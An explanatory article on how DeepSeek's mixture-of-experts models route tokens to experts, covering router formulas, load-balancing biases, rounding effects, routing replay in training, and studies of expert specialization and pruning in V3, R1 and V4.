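# Expert routing in DeepSeek models as evidence of how they compute

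## What are experts and routers in DeepSeek's models, and why look at them?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Most of their parameters are in thousands of small sub-networks called experts, and only a few of these run for each piece of text. In each MoE layer, a small component called the router selects which experts run. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so anyone with enough hardware can record which experts the routers select, or override the selection. Researchers have done both to try to learn how the models arrive at their answers.

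Routing is worth studying even in R1, which writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought before it answers. R1's training gives little reason to rely on that text as an account of how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a precursor, R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct final answers and for the right format. The engineers deliberately left the reasoning itself unconstrained. R1 went through more stages, with a reward for keeping to one language and reward models for helpfulness and safety, but none of these checked the text against what the network had computed.

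In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much the written reasoning of R1-0528, a later release of R1, can differ from its internal computation. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. A second language model made the same prediction from the text written so far. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes were accurate from early in the chain of thought, well before the text showed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, both predictions started near chance and improved at about the same rate. The difference between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond.

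R1's chain of thought is therefore some evidence of what the model computes, and on hard questions it seems to follow the computation closely. Backtracking and sudden realisations also appeared almost only in answers where the probes detected large shifts. But the text's reliability varies. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that language models often run several lines of computation in parallel during a chain of thought, and take shortcuts, while the text proceeds one step at a time. Finding out what R1 computes therefore requires looking inside the network, where the experts are the most conspicuous parts.

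### From a dense layer to an MoE layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 7,168 entries in V3. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" can differ depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings". Then the feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately. Each step adds its result to the hidden state rather than replacing it, which is called a residual connection.

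In a dense model, every feed-forward parameter is used for every token, so a bigger model needs more computation per token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer weakens this link between size and computation. It leaves attention unchanged but replaces the single feed-forward network with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Early MoE language models had few experts, often 8 or 16 in a layer, and sent each token to one or two of them. In *DeepSeekMoE*, the paper that introduced DeepSeek's design, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) saw two problems with this. Each expert has to handle very different kinds of tokens, and several experts learn the same common knowledge because all their tokens need it. To address the first problem, they split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them for each token. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows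 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation. To reduce the duplicated knowledge, they set aside shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router. The rest are called routed experts.

Dai and colleagues wanted each expert to learn focused knowledge that does not overlap with what the other experts learn. This design goal is a large part of why DeepSeek's experts look like promising units to study, but whether training met it is an empirical question.

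### One token through a V3 layer

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the arithmetic. Call the token's hidden state after attention $u$. (The published formulas leave out a normalization step, and so does this account.) The router holds one learned vector $e_i$ for each routed expert $i$, and computes an affinity score

$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i)$$

The product $u \cdot e_i$ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The router then takes the 8 highest scores out of 256. (A load-balancing bias and a cap on the number of machines per token also bear on this choice.) Each selected expert gets a gate weight, its share of the selected scores:

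$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\ \text{selected}} s_j}$$

For the other 248 experts $g_i$ is zero. The layer's output is the old hidden state, plus the shared expert's output, plus the weighted outputs of the routed experts:

$$h' = u + F_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_i g_i F_i(u)$$

In a toy example, the hidden state has only two entries, $u = (1, 2)$, and the router picks two of four routed experts.

| Routed expert | $e_i$ | $u \cdot e_i$ | Affinity score | Gate weight |
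|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.6, −1.0) | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1.6, 1.0) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (2.0, −1.0) | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The router selects experts 1 and 3, whose gate weights are 0.90/1.50 = 0.6 and 0.60/1.50 = 0.4. Suppose expert 1 returns (2, −1), expert 3 returns (−1, 1) and the shared expert returns (0.1, 0.3). The routed part is then 0.6 × (2, −1) + 0.4 × (−1, 1) = (0.8, −0.2), and the new hidden state is (1, 2) + (0.1, 0.3) + (0.8, −0.2) = (1.9, 2.1).

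Two features of the toy example also hold in V3. First, only the top-scoring experts are selected, so expert 4 contributed nothing even though it scored nearly as well as expert 3. Second, the gate weights show only how the selected experts compare with one another. Affinities of 0.09 and 0.06 would have produced the same weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The routed experts' outputs therefore get the same total weight whether a token matches every expert badly or matches a few of them very well.

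Each expert is itself a network of neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of an expert for the six MoE models it covers, none of them DeepSeek's. Two matrices each turn the hidden state into a list of values. The expert passes one list through a smooth threshold function, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entries of the product are the expert's neurons, and a third matrix turns them back into a vector the size of the hidden state. Each expert in V3 has 2,048 neurons, so even the smallest unit a router can select is a sizeable network.

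### How large the models are

V3 has 61 layers. The first three are dense, and the other 58 are MoE layers, each with one shared expert and 256 routed ones. That makes 14,848 routed experts, or 14,906 with the shared ones. Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) give the larger count in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, an early attempt to read and alter R1's routing, and compare it with the 448 experts in Mixtral 8x22B, an older MoE model. DeepSeek's numbers are no longer exceptional. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, lists Kimi K2, which has 384 routed experts in each MoE layer and, like V3, runs eight of them per token.

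V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. If its experts have the three-matrix form just described, each holds about 44 million parameters (3 × 7,168 × 2,048), and the routed experts together hold about 654 billion, nearly the whole model. Each token uses 8 routed experts in each of 58 layers, or 464 in total, which hold about 20 billion parameters. The other 17 billion or so active parameters are in attention, the shared experts, the dense layers and the input and output tables, and are active whatever the routers select.

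R1 has the same architecture and number of experts as V3. DeepSeek built it from V3-Base, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1, DeepSeek first used intermediate models to produce training examples, then went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with reinforcement learning. The chat version of V3 was trained separately from the same base, so a finding about an expert in one model need not hold for the expert with the same number in the other.

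Newer models have since replaced both. V4 followed in April 2026 in two sizes, one with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and one with 284 billion (13 billion active). It keeps the same kind of MoE layer, with some changes to the routing (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, an MoE model with 552 billion parameters that uses 8 billion per input token and 16 billion per output token, and began phasing out the larger V4 model in its favour.

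### What a routing record contains

A routing record for R1 lists the eight experts selected for each token at each of the 58 MoE layers. Dahlke and colleagues draw each token's record as a grid with 58 rows for the layers and 256 columns for the experts, marking eight cells in each row. They also add up the grids for all the tokens in a prompt, which shows how often each expert ran but not when.

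To record these choices, they ran R1 on a server with eight H100 graphics processors and modified vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model's weights and generates text with them. The modified program exposed the router of every layer while the model read the prompt (prefill) and while it wrote its answer (generation). Outsiders can't get such a record for a model they can reach only through a company's website, unless the company supplies it.

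Recording which experts the router selects has since become ordinary engineering, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers and another computes the update to the weights. When experts' scores are very close, tiny numerical differences between the two programs can send the same token to different experts in each. Engineers fix this by saving the choices made during generation and replaying them in training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that uses the engine SGLang to return the selected experts along with the generated tokens. In the setup described in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), vLLM writes them to a shared memory buffer as it generates. The same numerical differences slightly limit what interpreters can conclude from a record, since it comes from one run on one software stack, and another stack may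 select the other expert when two scores nearly tie.

The records are small. *EPIC* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper with experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller MoE model, describes storing each expert number in one byte in one case and four in another. One byte is enough for R1's 256 experts, so the record would take 464 bytes for one token and about 15 megabytes for a 32,000-token answer. *Miles v0.1* gives a figure of roughly 60 megabytes for a model of similar depth, which is consistent with four bytes per expert number. Saving the hidden states at the same 58 layers for the same answer, with two bytes per number, would take about 27 gigabytes.

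### What makes the record attractive

Routing records are appealing partly because they are easy to collect. The router has to select experts anyway, so recording its selections takes no training and no computation beyond copying the numbers out. The record is also discrete, since each expert either ran or did not. A hidden state, by contrast, is 7,168 unlabelled decimal numbers, and a researcher who wants to know whether it contains some idea has to build a tool and choose a threshold.

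The third reason to look at routing is that an unselected expert has a gate weight of exactly zero, so nothing stored in it directly affects that token at that layer. Dense models offer no comparable guarantee. Even if a neuron contributes very little, someone has to show that the small contribution doesn't matter. The guarantee is narrow, though, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, which may have passed through the expert. To rule an expert out of a whole answer, one has to check that it wasn't selected for any token of the prompt or the answer.

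An expert's presence in the routing record is much weaker evidence than its absence. An expert can run and change almost nothing, because its gate weight is low or its output is small. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues weight each neuron's activity by both the gate weight and the size of its output. We also can't tell from an expert's number what it computed. The record omits attention and the shared experts, which by the estimate above are part of the nearly half of active parameters that run whatever the router chooses.

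Researchers also have other methods for studying a network, which work on dense models as well as on R1. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the hidden state while the model runs to push its output towards some behaviour, such as refusing a request. They often compute this vector by taking the average hidden state over prompts that produce the behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not.

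Dahlke and colleagues argue that experts offer a similar kind of explanation and control without the large training effort of an SAE, because experts already specialize as the model learns to predict text. Using experts does avoid that extra training, but it is much less clear whether they are as informative as SAE features, because the two come from different training goals. SAE training directly favors descriptions with few active parts. A router is trained to choose experts in a way that helps the model predict text while keeping them about equally busy, and neither goal requires experts to have roles that a person could name.

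In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues still described expert specialization as controversial. Some studies find experts that run more often on particular subjects, while others find that the router's choices depend mostly on the token's identity or on grammar. An expert that runs whenever R1 does algebra might hold information about algebra or might respond to digits and equals signs, and the routing record would look the same either way.

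## What besides the content of the text decides which experts run?

A routing record from V3 or R1 shows only roughly which experts suited each token best. DeepSeek trained these models on a large cluster, where one overloaded expert holds up all the others and sending tokens between machines takes time. It changed the selection rule to deal with both problems. Rounding errors also change some of the selections.

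### The balancing bias

If nothing prevents it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster and attract still more tokens. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty in the training objective for uneven use, but a strong penalty can pull the router away from the experts that would predict the text best. V3 relies mainly on a different method, which DeepSeek calls auxiliary-loss-free load balancing. Each routed expert $i$ has a bias $b_i$, and the router compares experts by $s_i + b_i$ instead of the affinity $s_i$ alone. After every training step, the training software counts how many tokens each expert received and adjusts the bias:

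$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} b_i - \gamma & \text{if expert } i \text{ was overloaded} \\ b_i + \gamma & \text{if expert } i \text{ was underloaded} \end{cases}$$

According to the V3 technical report, $\gamma$ was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and zero for the last 500 billion.

The bias affects only which experts the router selects. Suppose one of the eight places is left, and the two best remaining experts have affinities of 0.62 and 0.60. If their biases are −0.02 and +0.02, their scores become 0.60 and 0.62, so the router picks the second expert, although the first matches the token better. The second expert's gate weight then depends on its original affinity of 0.60. Biases of this size take only 20 training steps to build up from zero.

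The router code in Hugging Face's *modeling deepseek*, a public implementation of V3, also takes the gate weights from the scores without the bias. It then multiplies them by a constant, 2.5 in R1's settings, that does not appear in the technical report's formulas. The routed experts' weights therefore add up to 2.5 for every token, rather than 1.

In the released models, each expert has a fixed bias that applies to every token, so the biases distort some comparisons more than others. If an expert runs on 10% of the tokens in maths problems and 2% of the tokens in poems, its own bias can't explain the difference. But if one expert runs more often than another on the same text, it may simply have a higher bias. An expert with a large positive bias probably runs on many tokens that match it poorly, and a list of those tokens would make its role look vaguer than it is. Researchers can check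 for this because the released weights include the biases, and researchers can save the affinities along with the selections.

V3 also has a small auxiliary loss, which applies to each training sequence separately. For a sequence of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{256} f_i P_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{256}{8T}\,n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens for which expert $i$ has one of the eight highest affinities, and $P_i$ is the expert's average share of the layer's total affinity. If the sequence uses all experts equally, every $f_i$ is 1 and the sum is 1. If the same eight experts have the highest affinities for every token, each of them has an $f_i$ of 32, so the sum can approach 32. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001, the penalty ranges from 0.0001 to about 0.003, far smaller than the loss for predicting text.

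This loss is harder to correct for than the bias because it shapes the router's own vectors, leaving no separate number to subtract. It penalizes using the same few experts throughout one text, which slightly discourages experts from specializing in a single subject. Both the loss and the bias also discourage routing by features that all tokens share, since that would send every token to the same experts.

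### The limit on machines

For training, DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts of each layer over eight machines, or nodes, with 32 on each. A token's hidden state has to travel to every node that holds one of its selected experts, so V3 limits each token to at most four nodes. The router adds the two highest expert scores on each node, keeps the four nodes with the highest sums, and picks the best eight experts among the 128 on those nodes. It uses two scores per node because eight experts on four nodes average two per node.

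This rule can exclude the highest-scoring expert in the layer. Suppose one expert scores 0.90 and the next best on its node scores 0.20, for a sum of 1.10. Four other nodes each have two experts at 0.59, for a sum of 1.18. The router keeps those four nodes and selects their eight experts at 0.59. A record of the selected experts then doesn't distinguish the excluded expert that scored 0.90 from one that scored 0.01.

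The limit still applies after training, even when R1 runs on a single server and there is no traffic between machines to save. The settings for R1-0528 in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* still divide the experts into eight groups and allow four. These groups used to correspond to nodes and are now blocks of 32 consecutive expert numbers. R1's released code ranks each group by its two best experts, in a line that waynebian quoted in *Question about experts select* to ask why it ignores the other scores. In the serving software vLLM, the *hpu grouped topk router*, a version for Intel's AI chips, also enforces the limit by masking every expert outside the chosen groups before it makes the selection.

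Whether an expert runs in R1 depends partly on its neighbours, the other experts in its group. The released code ranks the groups by scores that already include the balancing bias, so an expert can also lose its place because of a neighbour's bias. Only about 17% of all possible sets of eight experts fit into four groups, so experts in the same group tend to run together more often than experts in different groups, even if their functions are unrelated. A researcher who looks for teams of experts by counting which ones run together should compare pairs within a group only with other pairs within a group.

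### Near-ties and rounding

Rounding can change which of two nearly tied experts runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a dense model, this usually changes a layer's output only slightly, but in an MoE model it can swap one expert for another, which makes the layer add a noticeably different vector to the hidden state.

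The software running a model can change which experts it selects. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, a text-generation program. They then ran the same text through the same model in Megatron, a training program, and about 10% of the routers selected different experts. For 94% of tokens, at least one layer used a different expert, and on average about six routers per token differed. R1 chooses from twice as many experts in each layer as this Qwen model, so there is no obvious reason to expect its routing to be steadier.

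The selections are this fragile because the last expert selected usually scores only slightly higher than the first one left out. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures this gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in OLMoE, a smaller open MoE model. The median gap in the routers' raw scores was between 0.047 and 0.078, and 62–79% of decisions had a gap below 0.1. These models turn raw scores into weights with an exponential function, so with a gap of 0.05, the ninth-ranked expert would get about 95% of the eighth's weight.

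When the researchers compressed the models' weights to 4 bits per number, 40–57% of the expert selections changed. They then forced the compressed models to use the original experts and gate weights. This prevented only 7–15% of the cases in which 4-bit compression had changed the model's top choice, but 48–66% under milder, 8-bit compression. Changes in routing therefore caused much of the effect at 8 bits, where the other errors were small. At 4 bits, most of the effect came from those other errors, even though about half of the selections had changed.

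Many swaps do little harm partly because they usually involve the weakest of the selected experts. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports evidence from an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, which selects 6 of 64 experts. After compression to 2 bits, 95.9% of the experts that lost their place still ranked in the top 16. A routing record without scores lists clear winners and near-ties in the same way, so it doesn't show which entries are reliable.

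Some expert swaps come before a visible change in the answer. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, studied V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and changed only how the software adds up the outputs of the selected experts. With the prompt "why the sheep", one change led the router in layer 3 to replace expert 225 with expert 143 and keep the other five. The next four generated tokens stayed the same, but then the sheep were "not in the pen" instead of "not in the fold". Zhu tried four ways of adding, each with 192 combinations of prompt and order. Three changed the routing every time, while the fourth, which matched the rounding of the original software, never did. These were deliberate changes on one machine, so they don't show how often ordinary software causes such differences. Zhu also never held the routing fixed, so we can't tell whether the swapped expert caused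 the change in wording.

In reinforcement learning, such mismatches mean that an update can train experts that had no part in producing the answer. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the token probabilities computed by SGLang and Megatron. The divergence was 0.0015 for the Qwen MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense Qwen model. When they replayed the recorded expert selections in training, a method called Rollout Routing Replay (R3), the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's figure.

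R3 replays only the choice of experts, and the training program still computes its own gate weights, so most of the extra disagreement in the MoE model must have come from that choice. This is good evidence that the choice of experts affects the output. In one setting, training collapsed after 60 steps without R3 and ran for the full 180 steps with it. R3 also prevented a collapse in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small predecessor of V3. *Relax* (2026) reports that R3 reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% in separate tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

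DeepSeek uses a similar method called Keep Routing, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes as crucial for stable reinforcement learning of MoE models. DeepSeek has used it since V3-0324, an update of V3 from March 2025. The original R1 came out two months earlier, so it was probably trained without Keep Routing, while R1-0528 was probably trained with it. Reinforcement learning may therefore have adjusted some experts in the original R1 for tokens that those experts had not processed when the model wrote its answer.

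Rounding during training also affects which role each expert ends up with. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in how engineers spread the work across processors. In the first 16 steps, almost all the routing decisions that changed were near-ties. After that the weights began to differ, and from step 128 on the runs disagreed on most decisions, including ones with wide margins. The resulting models were about equally good. An expert's number therefore has meaning only within one set of weights, and if DeepSeek trained V3 again on the same data, expert 143 would probably have a different role.

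This noise matters less for averages than for single cases. If an expert runs five times as often on maths as on poetry over thousands of tokens, a few swaps between experts with nearly equal scores will not account for the difference. But it would be rash to explain an answer by one expert running at one token, at least without the scores or a second run on different software.

### How much a routing record can hold

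Even a noise-free record of which experts ran is a very compressed description of what the model did. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 256, so one layer's selection can carry at most about 48.5 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of that number), and the selections in all 58 MoE layers can carry at most about 2,800 bits per token. The selected experts in a layer can come from at most four groups, which lowers these figures to about 46 bits and 2,700 bits.

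At 16 bits per number, the 7,168 numbers of the hidden state take about 115,000 bits in each layer, roughly 2,400 times as many as the selection of experts. The bit counts for the hidden state and the selection are both upper limits on the information they carry, because the last digits of a hidden state are partly noise and some combinations of experts are far more common than others.

Still, one layer's selection of experts can hold up to 48.5 bits, and it takes only 17 bits to identify one of the about 129,000 tokens in V3's vocabulary. The selection could identify the current token and have more than 30 bits left for its context or the task. But this calculation gives only the maximum amount of information a selection can hold. The maximum would be the same if the router looked up experts in a fixed list by token, and the selection would then contain no information about the context.

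The record also leaves out information about the experts that did run. Two tokens can have the same eight experts in a layer while one expert has a gate weight of 0.30 for the first token and 0.05 for the second. Saving the gate weights would fix this and add only eight numbers per layer. The lack of each expert's output is a bigger gap, because an expert can add quite different vectors to the hidden state for two tokens routed to it.

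The routing record also omits attention and the shared expert. If R1 uses a number it computed 500 tokens earlier, attention has to retrieve that number, and the record can reflect this only indirectly, when the change in the hidden state alters a router's choice of experts. Identical records for two tokens are therefore weak evidence that the model performed the same computation on both.

### What changed in V4

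The V4 models keep the balancing bias and the small sequence-wise loss, but several other parts of the routing are different.

| | V3 and R1 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected per layer | 8 of 256 | 6 of 256 | 6 of 384 |
| MoE layers with a learned choice of experts | 58 | 40 | 58 |
| MoE layers with a fixed choice for each token | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Limit on groups | 4 of 8 | none | none |
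| Maximum information per learned layer | 46 bits | 38 bits | 42 bits |
| Maximum per token, learned layers only | 2,700 bits | 1,500 bits | 2,400 bits |

Removing the limit on nodes makes the record easier to interpret. If a layer with learned routing in V4 doesn't select an expert, that expert's score, including the bias, was no higher than any selected expert's. An expert can no longer be excluded because the others on its node scored low. Each selected expert also has a sixth of the total gate weight on average, up from an eighth in V3.

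V4 also uses a different affinity formula. V3's sigmoid function can't exceed 1, so a very good match scores hardly better than a good one. V4 uses the square root of the softplus function, which has no upper limit. If two experts have raw scores of 1 and 4, the second's gate weight is about 1.3 times the first's under V3's formula and about 1.7 times under V4's. V4's gate weights can therefore show more clearly which of the selected experts matched best, which is another reason to save them.

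V4 does not learn which experts to use in its first three MoE layers. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns them based only on the token, so "bank" always gets the same experts in a given layer, whether the text is about rivers or savings. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this as a replacement for the dense layers at the start of V3. Tests of whether V4 routes by word or by meaning have to exclude these three layers, because including them would make the learned routing look more word-based than it is.

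The hash layers could also serve as a control. Texts about chemistry and law contain different words, so some experts in these layers will run more often on one subject than on the other, even though the routing can't take the subject itself into account. The size of that difference shows how much experts can appear to specialize because of vocabulary alone. Researchers could then check whether the difference is larger in the layers with learned routing.

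DeepSeek also wrote V4's low-level software so that a token's result is exactly the same regardless of which other requests are processed with it, and so that training and generation match bit for bit. Near-ties between experts should therefore come out the same way each time the model runs on that software. Other software can still round differently, as Zhu's experiments with V4-Flash show, so a published record of V4's routing should name the program that produced it.

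The last change affected only training. DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the training loss, traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers, and found that routing seemed to make these values worse. Its remedy, Anticipatory Routing, selected experts with an older copy of the model's parameters while computing everything else with the current ones. This broke the cycle in which routing and extreme values reinforced each other. The training software switched it on when the loss jumped and off again after a while.

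While Anticipatory Routing was on, V4's experts learned from tokens that a slightly outdated router had assigned to them. This might have left the experts less suited to the tokens they now receive, but probably not by much, since ordinary training followed each time. The finished model selects experts with its current parameters, so Anticipatory Routing doesn't affect how its routing is recorded.

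## Do DeepSeek's experts divide the work by subject?

DeepSeek's experts divide the work by subject to some extent. When researchers removed the experts that R1 uses mainly for maths, its maths score fell by about ten points and its science and coding scores barely changed. But R1 still solved two thirds of the maths problems, and other studies find experts that are active on every subject. Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they measured different things.

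### DeepSeek's own evidence

Dai and colleagues tested whether their design makes experts specialize. They used a model with 2 billion parameters that runs one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts for each token. They measured its loss on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

In one test, DeepSeek's researchers blocked the highest-scoring experts for each token and let the router choose from the rest. They did the same to a conventional MoE model with 16 larger experts per layer, which had the same loss of 1.808 before any blocking. The DeepSeek model's loss rose more, so its remaining experts were worse substitutes for the blocked ones. This is good evidence that the experts learned different things, but those things need not be subjects, since experts that divided the work by grammar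 would produce the same result.

In another test, they switched off the shared expert and had the router select one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell to about 55% of its former value. A dense model with a tenth of the parameters had a lower loss, 2.060. Some of the increase probably came from running the model in a configuration it was never trained in. Still, the shared expert clearly did something that the routed experts could not.

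In the V3 technical report, DeepSeek compares two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with an auxiliary balancing loss and one with the adjustable biases that V3 uses. It plots how often each expert ran on three parts of the Pile: English Wikipedia, code from GitHub and maths problems. Expert use differed more between the three in the model without the auxiliary loss.

V3's biases probably leave more room for specialization because they respond to whole training batches. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, which stood in for subjects. They measured routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. When training balanced the experts within each sequence of text, more even use lowered purity. Balancing over many sequences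 at once eased this conflict, because an expert could be used heavily for one text and not at all for the next. DeepSeek's biases and an auxiliary loss both worked well at that wider scope, so the biases themselves may not be the reason for the greater specialization.

In *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) found a much sharper division in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts for each token. They took two samples of text from each of six tasks: maths, code, turning instructions for home appliances into a structured format, summarizing customer-service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee into English. They then compared the samples' top six experts in each layer. Samples from the same task shared nearly all six, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

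They then trained only the experts most relevant to each task, roughly 5–15% of the total, and froze the rest of the model. The average score on the tasks rose from 33.6 to 50.2, compared with 51.0 when they trained every parameter. The experts a task uses most are therefore good places to add a skill. But this doesn't show that they had the skill before, since training can put new knowledge in whichever parameters aren't frozen. The six tasks also differ in language, format and vocabulary, so a router could separate them by those features rather than by subject.

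### Removing experts from R1

The most direct evidence about R1 comes from an attempt to make it smaller. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) recorded R1's gate weights on competition maths (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), then ranked the 256 routed experts in each layer by total gate weight. The top 16 were largely different for the three subjects, especially in the middle and later layers. The top 128 overlapped more, as expected, since even two random halves of the experts would share about half their members.

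They then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one of the three subjects and tested R1 again. The scores are percentages.

| Experts removed | Maths (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Maths only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Coding only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal lowered R1's score by 8 to 12 points on the matching subject and by at most about 2 points on the others. The removed experts must do something particular to maths, science or coding, or at least to these kinds of test, because merely having fewer experts would have lowered all three scores. Dong and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the subject from that of the kind of test, because they chose the experts using questions in the same format as the test questions. R1 still scored 67.3%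 in maths after the removal, so its ability there doesn't depend only on experts reserved for maths.

They went on to remove half of R1's routed experts with a method called EASY-EP. It gives each expert a score

$$I_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert F_i(u_t)\rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(u_t, \tilde u_t)\bigr)$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the expert's gate weight for token $t$, $\lVert F_i(u_t)\rVert$ is the size of its output, and $\tilde u_t$ is the hidden state after the routed experts have added their outputs to $u_t$. The last factor gives more weight to tokens whose hidden state the routed experts turn in a new direction. For each domain, they ran R1 on 25 sample questions and kept the 128 experts with the highest scores in each layer.

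| Which routed experts R1 kept | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 67.2 |
| 128 with the highest EASY-EP scores | 66.6 |
| 128 with the most gate weight | 56.5 |
| 128 that ran most often | 31.6 |
| 128 at random | 17.4 |

R1 can therefore do without half of its routed experts in any one domain, as long as the right half remains. A bare routing record only lets us count how often each expert runs, and that count was a poor way to find the right half. Choosing the experts with the most gate weight gave about 90% of the same experts, yet R1 scored 25 points higher, so a few experts can evidently matter a great deal. Counting worked much better in V3-0324, which doesn't write long chains of thought. Its average score fell only from 54.1 to 51.4. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages R1's ability to sustain long answers.

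The pruned models did much worse outside the chosen domain. With the half selected for maths, R1's score fell from 70.9 to 46.9 in science, from 92.7 to 46.4 on medical exam questions, and from 40.5 to 3.5 on tasks in a computer's operating system. With the half selected for coding, R1's maths score fell to 38.0. The half selected for science did less damage to related subjects, leaving R1 with 64.6 in maths and 75.9 in medicine.

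Maths, coding, science and medicine must share many of the experts they need. When Dong and colleagues averaged each expert's scores over all the domains and kept a single set of 128 experts per layer, half of the total, R1 still reached 61.5 on average, 91% of the full model's result. The shared experts are not simply the ones that matter for ordinary text, because when the team selected experts on general web pages instead, R1 solved none of the maths or coding problems and did little better than guessing in science.

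### Experts that are busy on every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion to the DeepSeek team's about V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains and averaged the router's weights within each. They then compared the top six experts of different domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share five experts score 5/7, or 0.71. The average similarity was 0.87, so most pairs of domains shared five or all six of their top experts.

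A "standing committee" consists of experts that rank high, with little variation, in more than 80% of the domains. V2-Lite's committees have one to four members and receive between 20% and 70% of a layer's routing weight, even though the model has two shared experts. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts, have committees of similar size.

The two results for V2-Lite conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek averaged over all the tokens of very different texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded the router only at the last token of each question. MMLU questions all have the same format, so a chemistry question and a law question probably end in similar tokens, and at that point in both the model is about to choose an option. The router could well pick the same experts there even if it picked different ones in the middle of the two questions.

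A second dataset partly supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the analysis of V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees with a large share of the weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only 8 of the 32 committee members for the exam questions also belong to the web-text committee of the same layer. Chance would give about one, so some experts do seem to be used heavily on very different text, but most of the committee depends on the input.

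Committee members are also important to the model's answers. V2-Lite answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly, but only 12%, 9% or 3% when the researchers suppressed the committee in a single early, middle or late layer. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Lost knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because random guesses among four options would be right about 25% of the time, and only 5% of the answers V2-Lite gave after the late-layer suppression were right. The suppression probably damaged the way the model gives an answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare suppressing the committee with suppressing random experts or others that run equally often.

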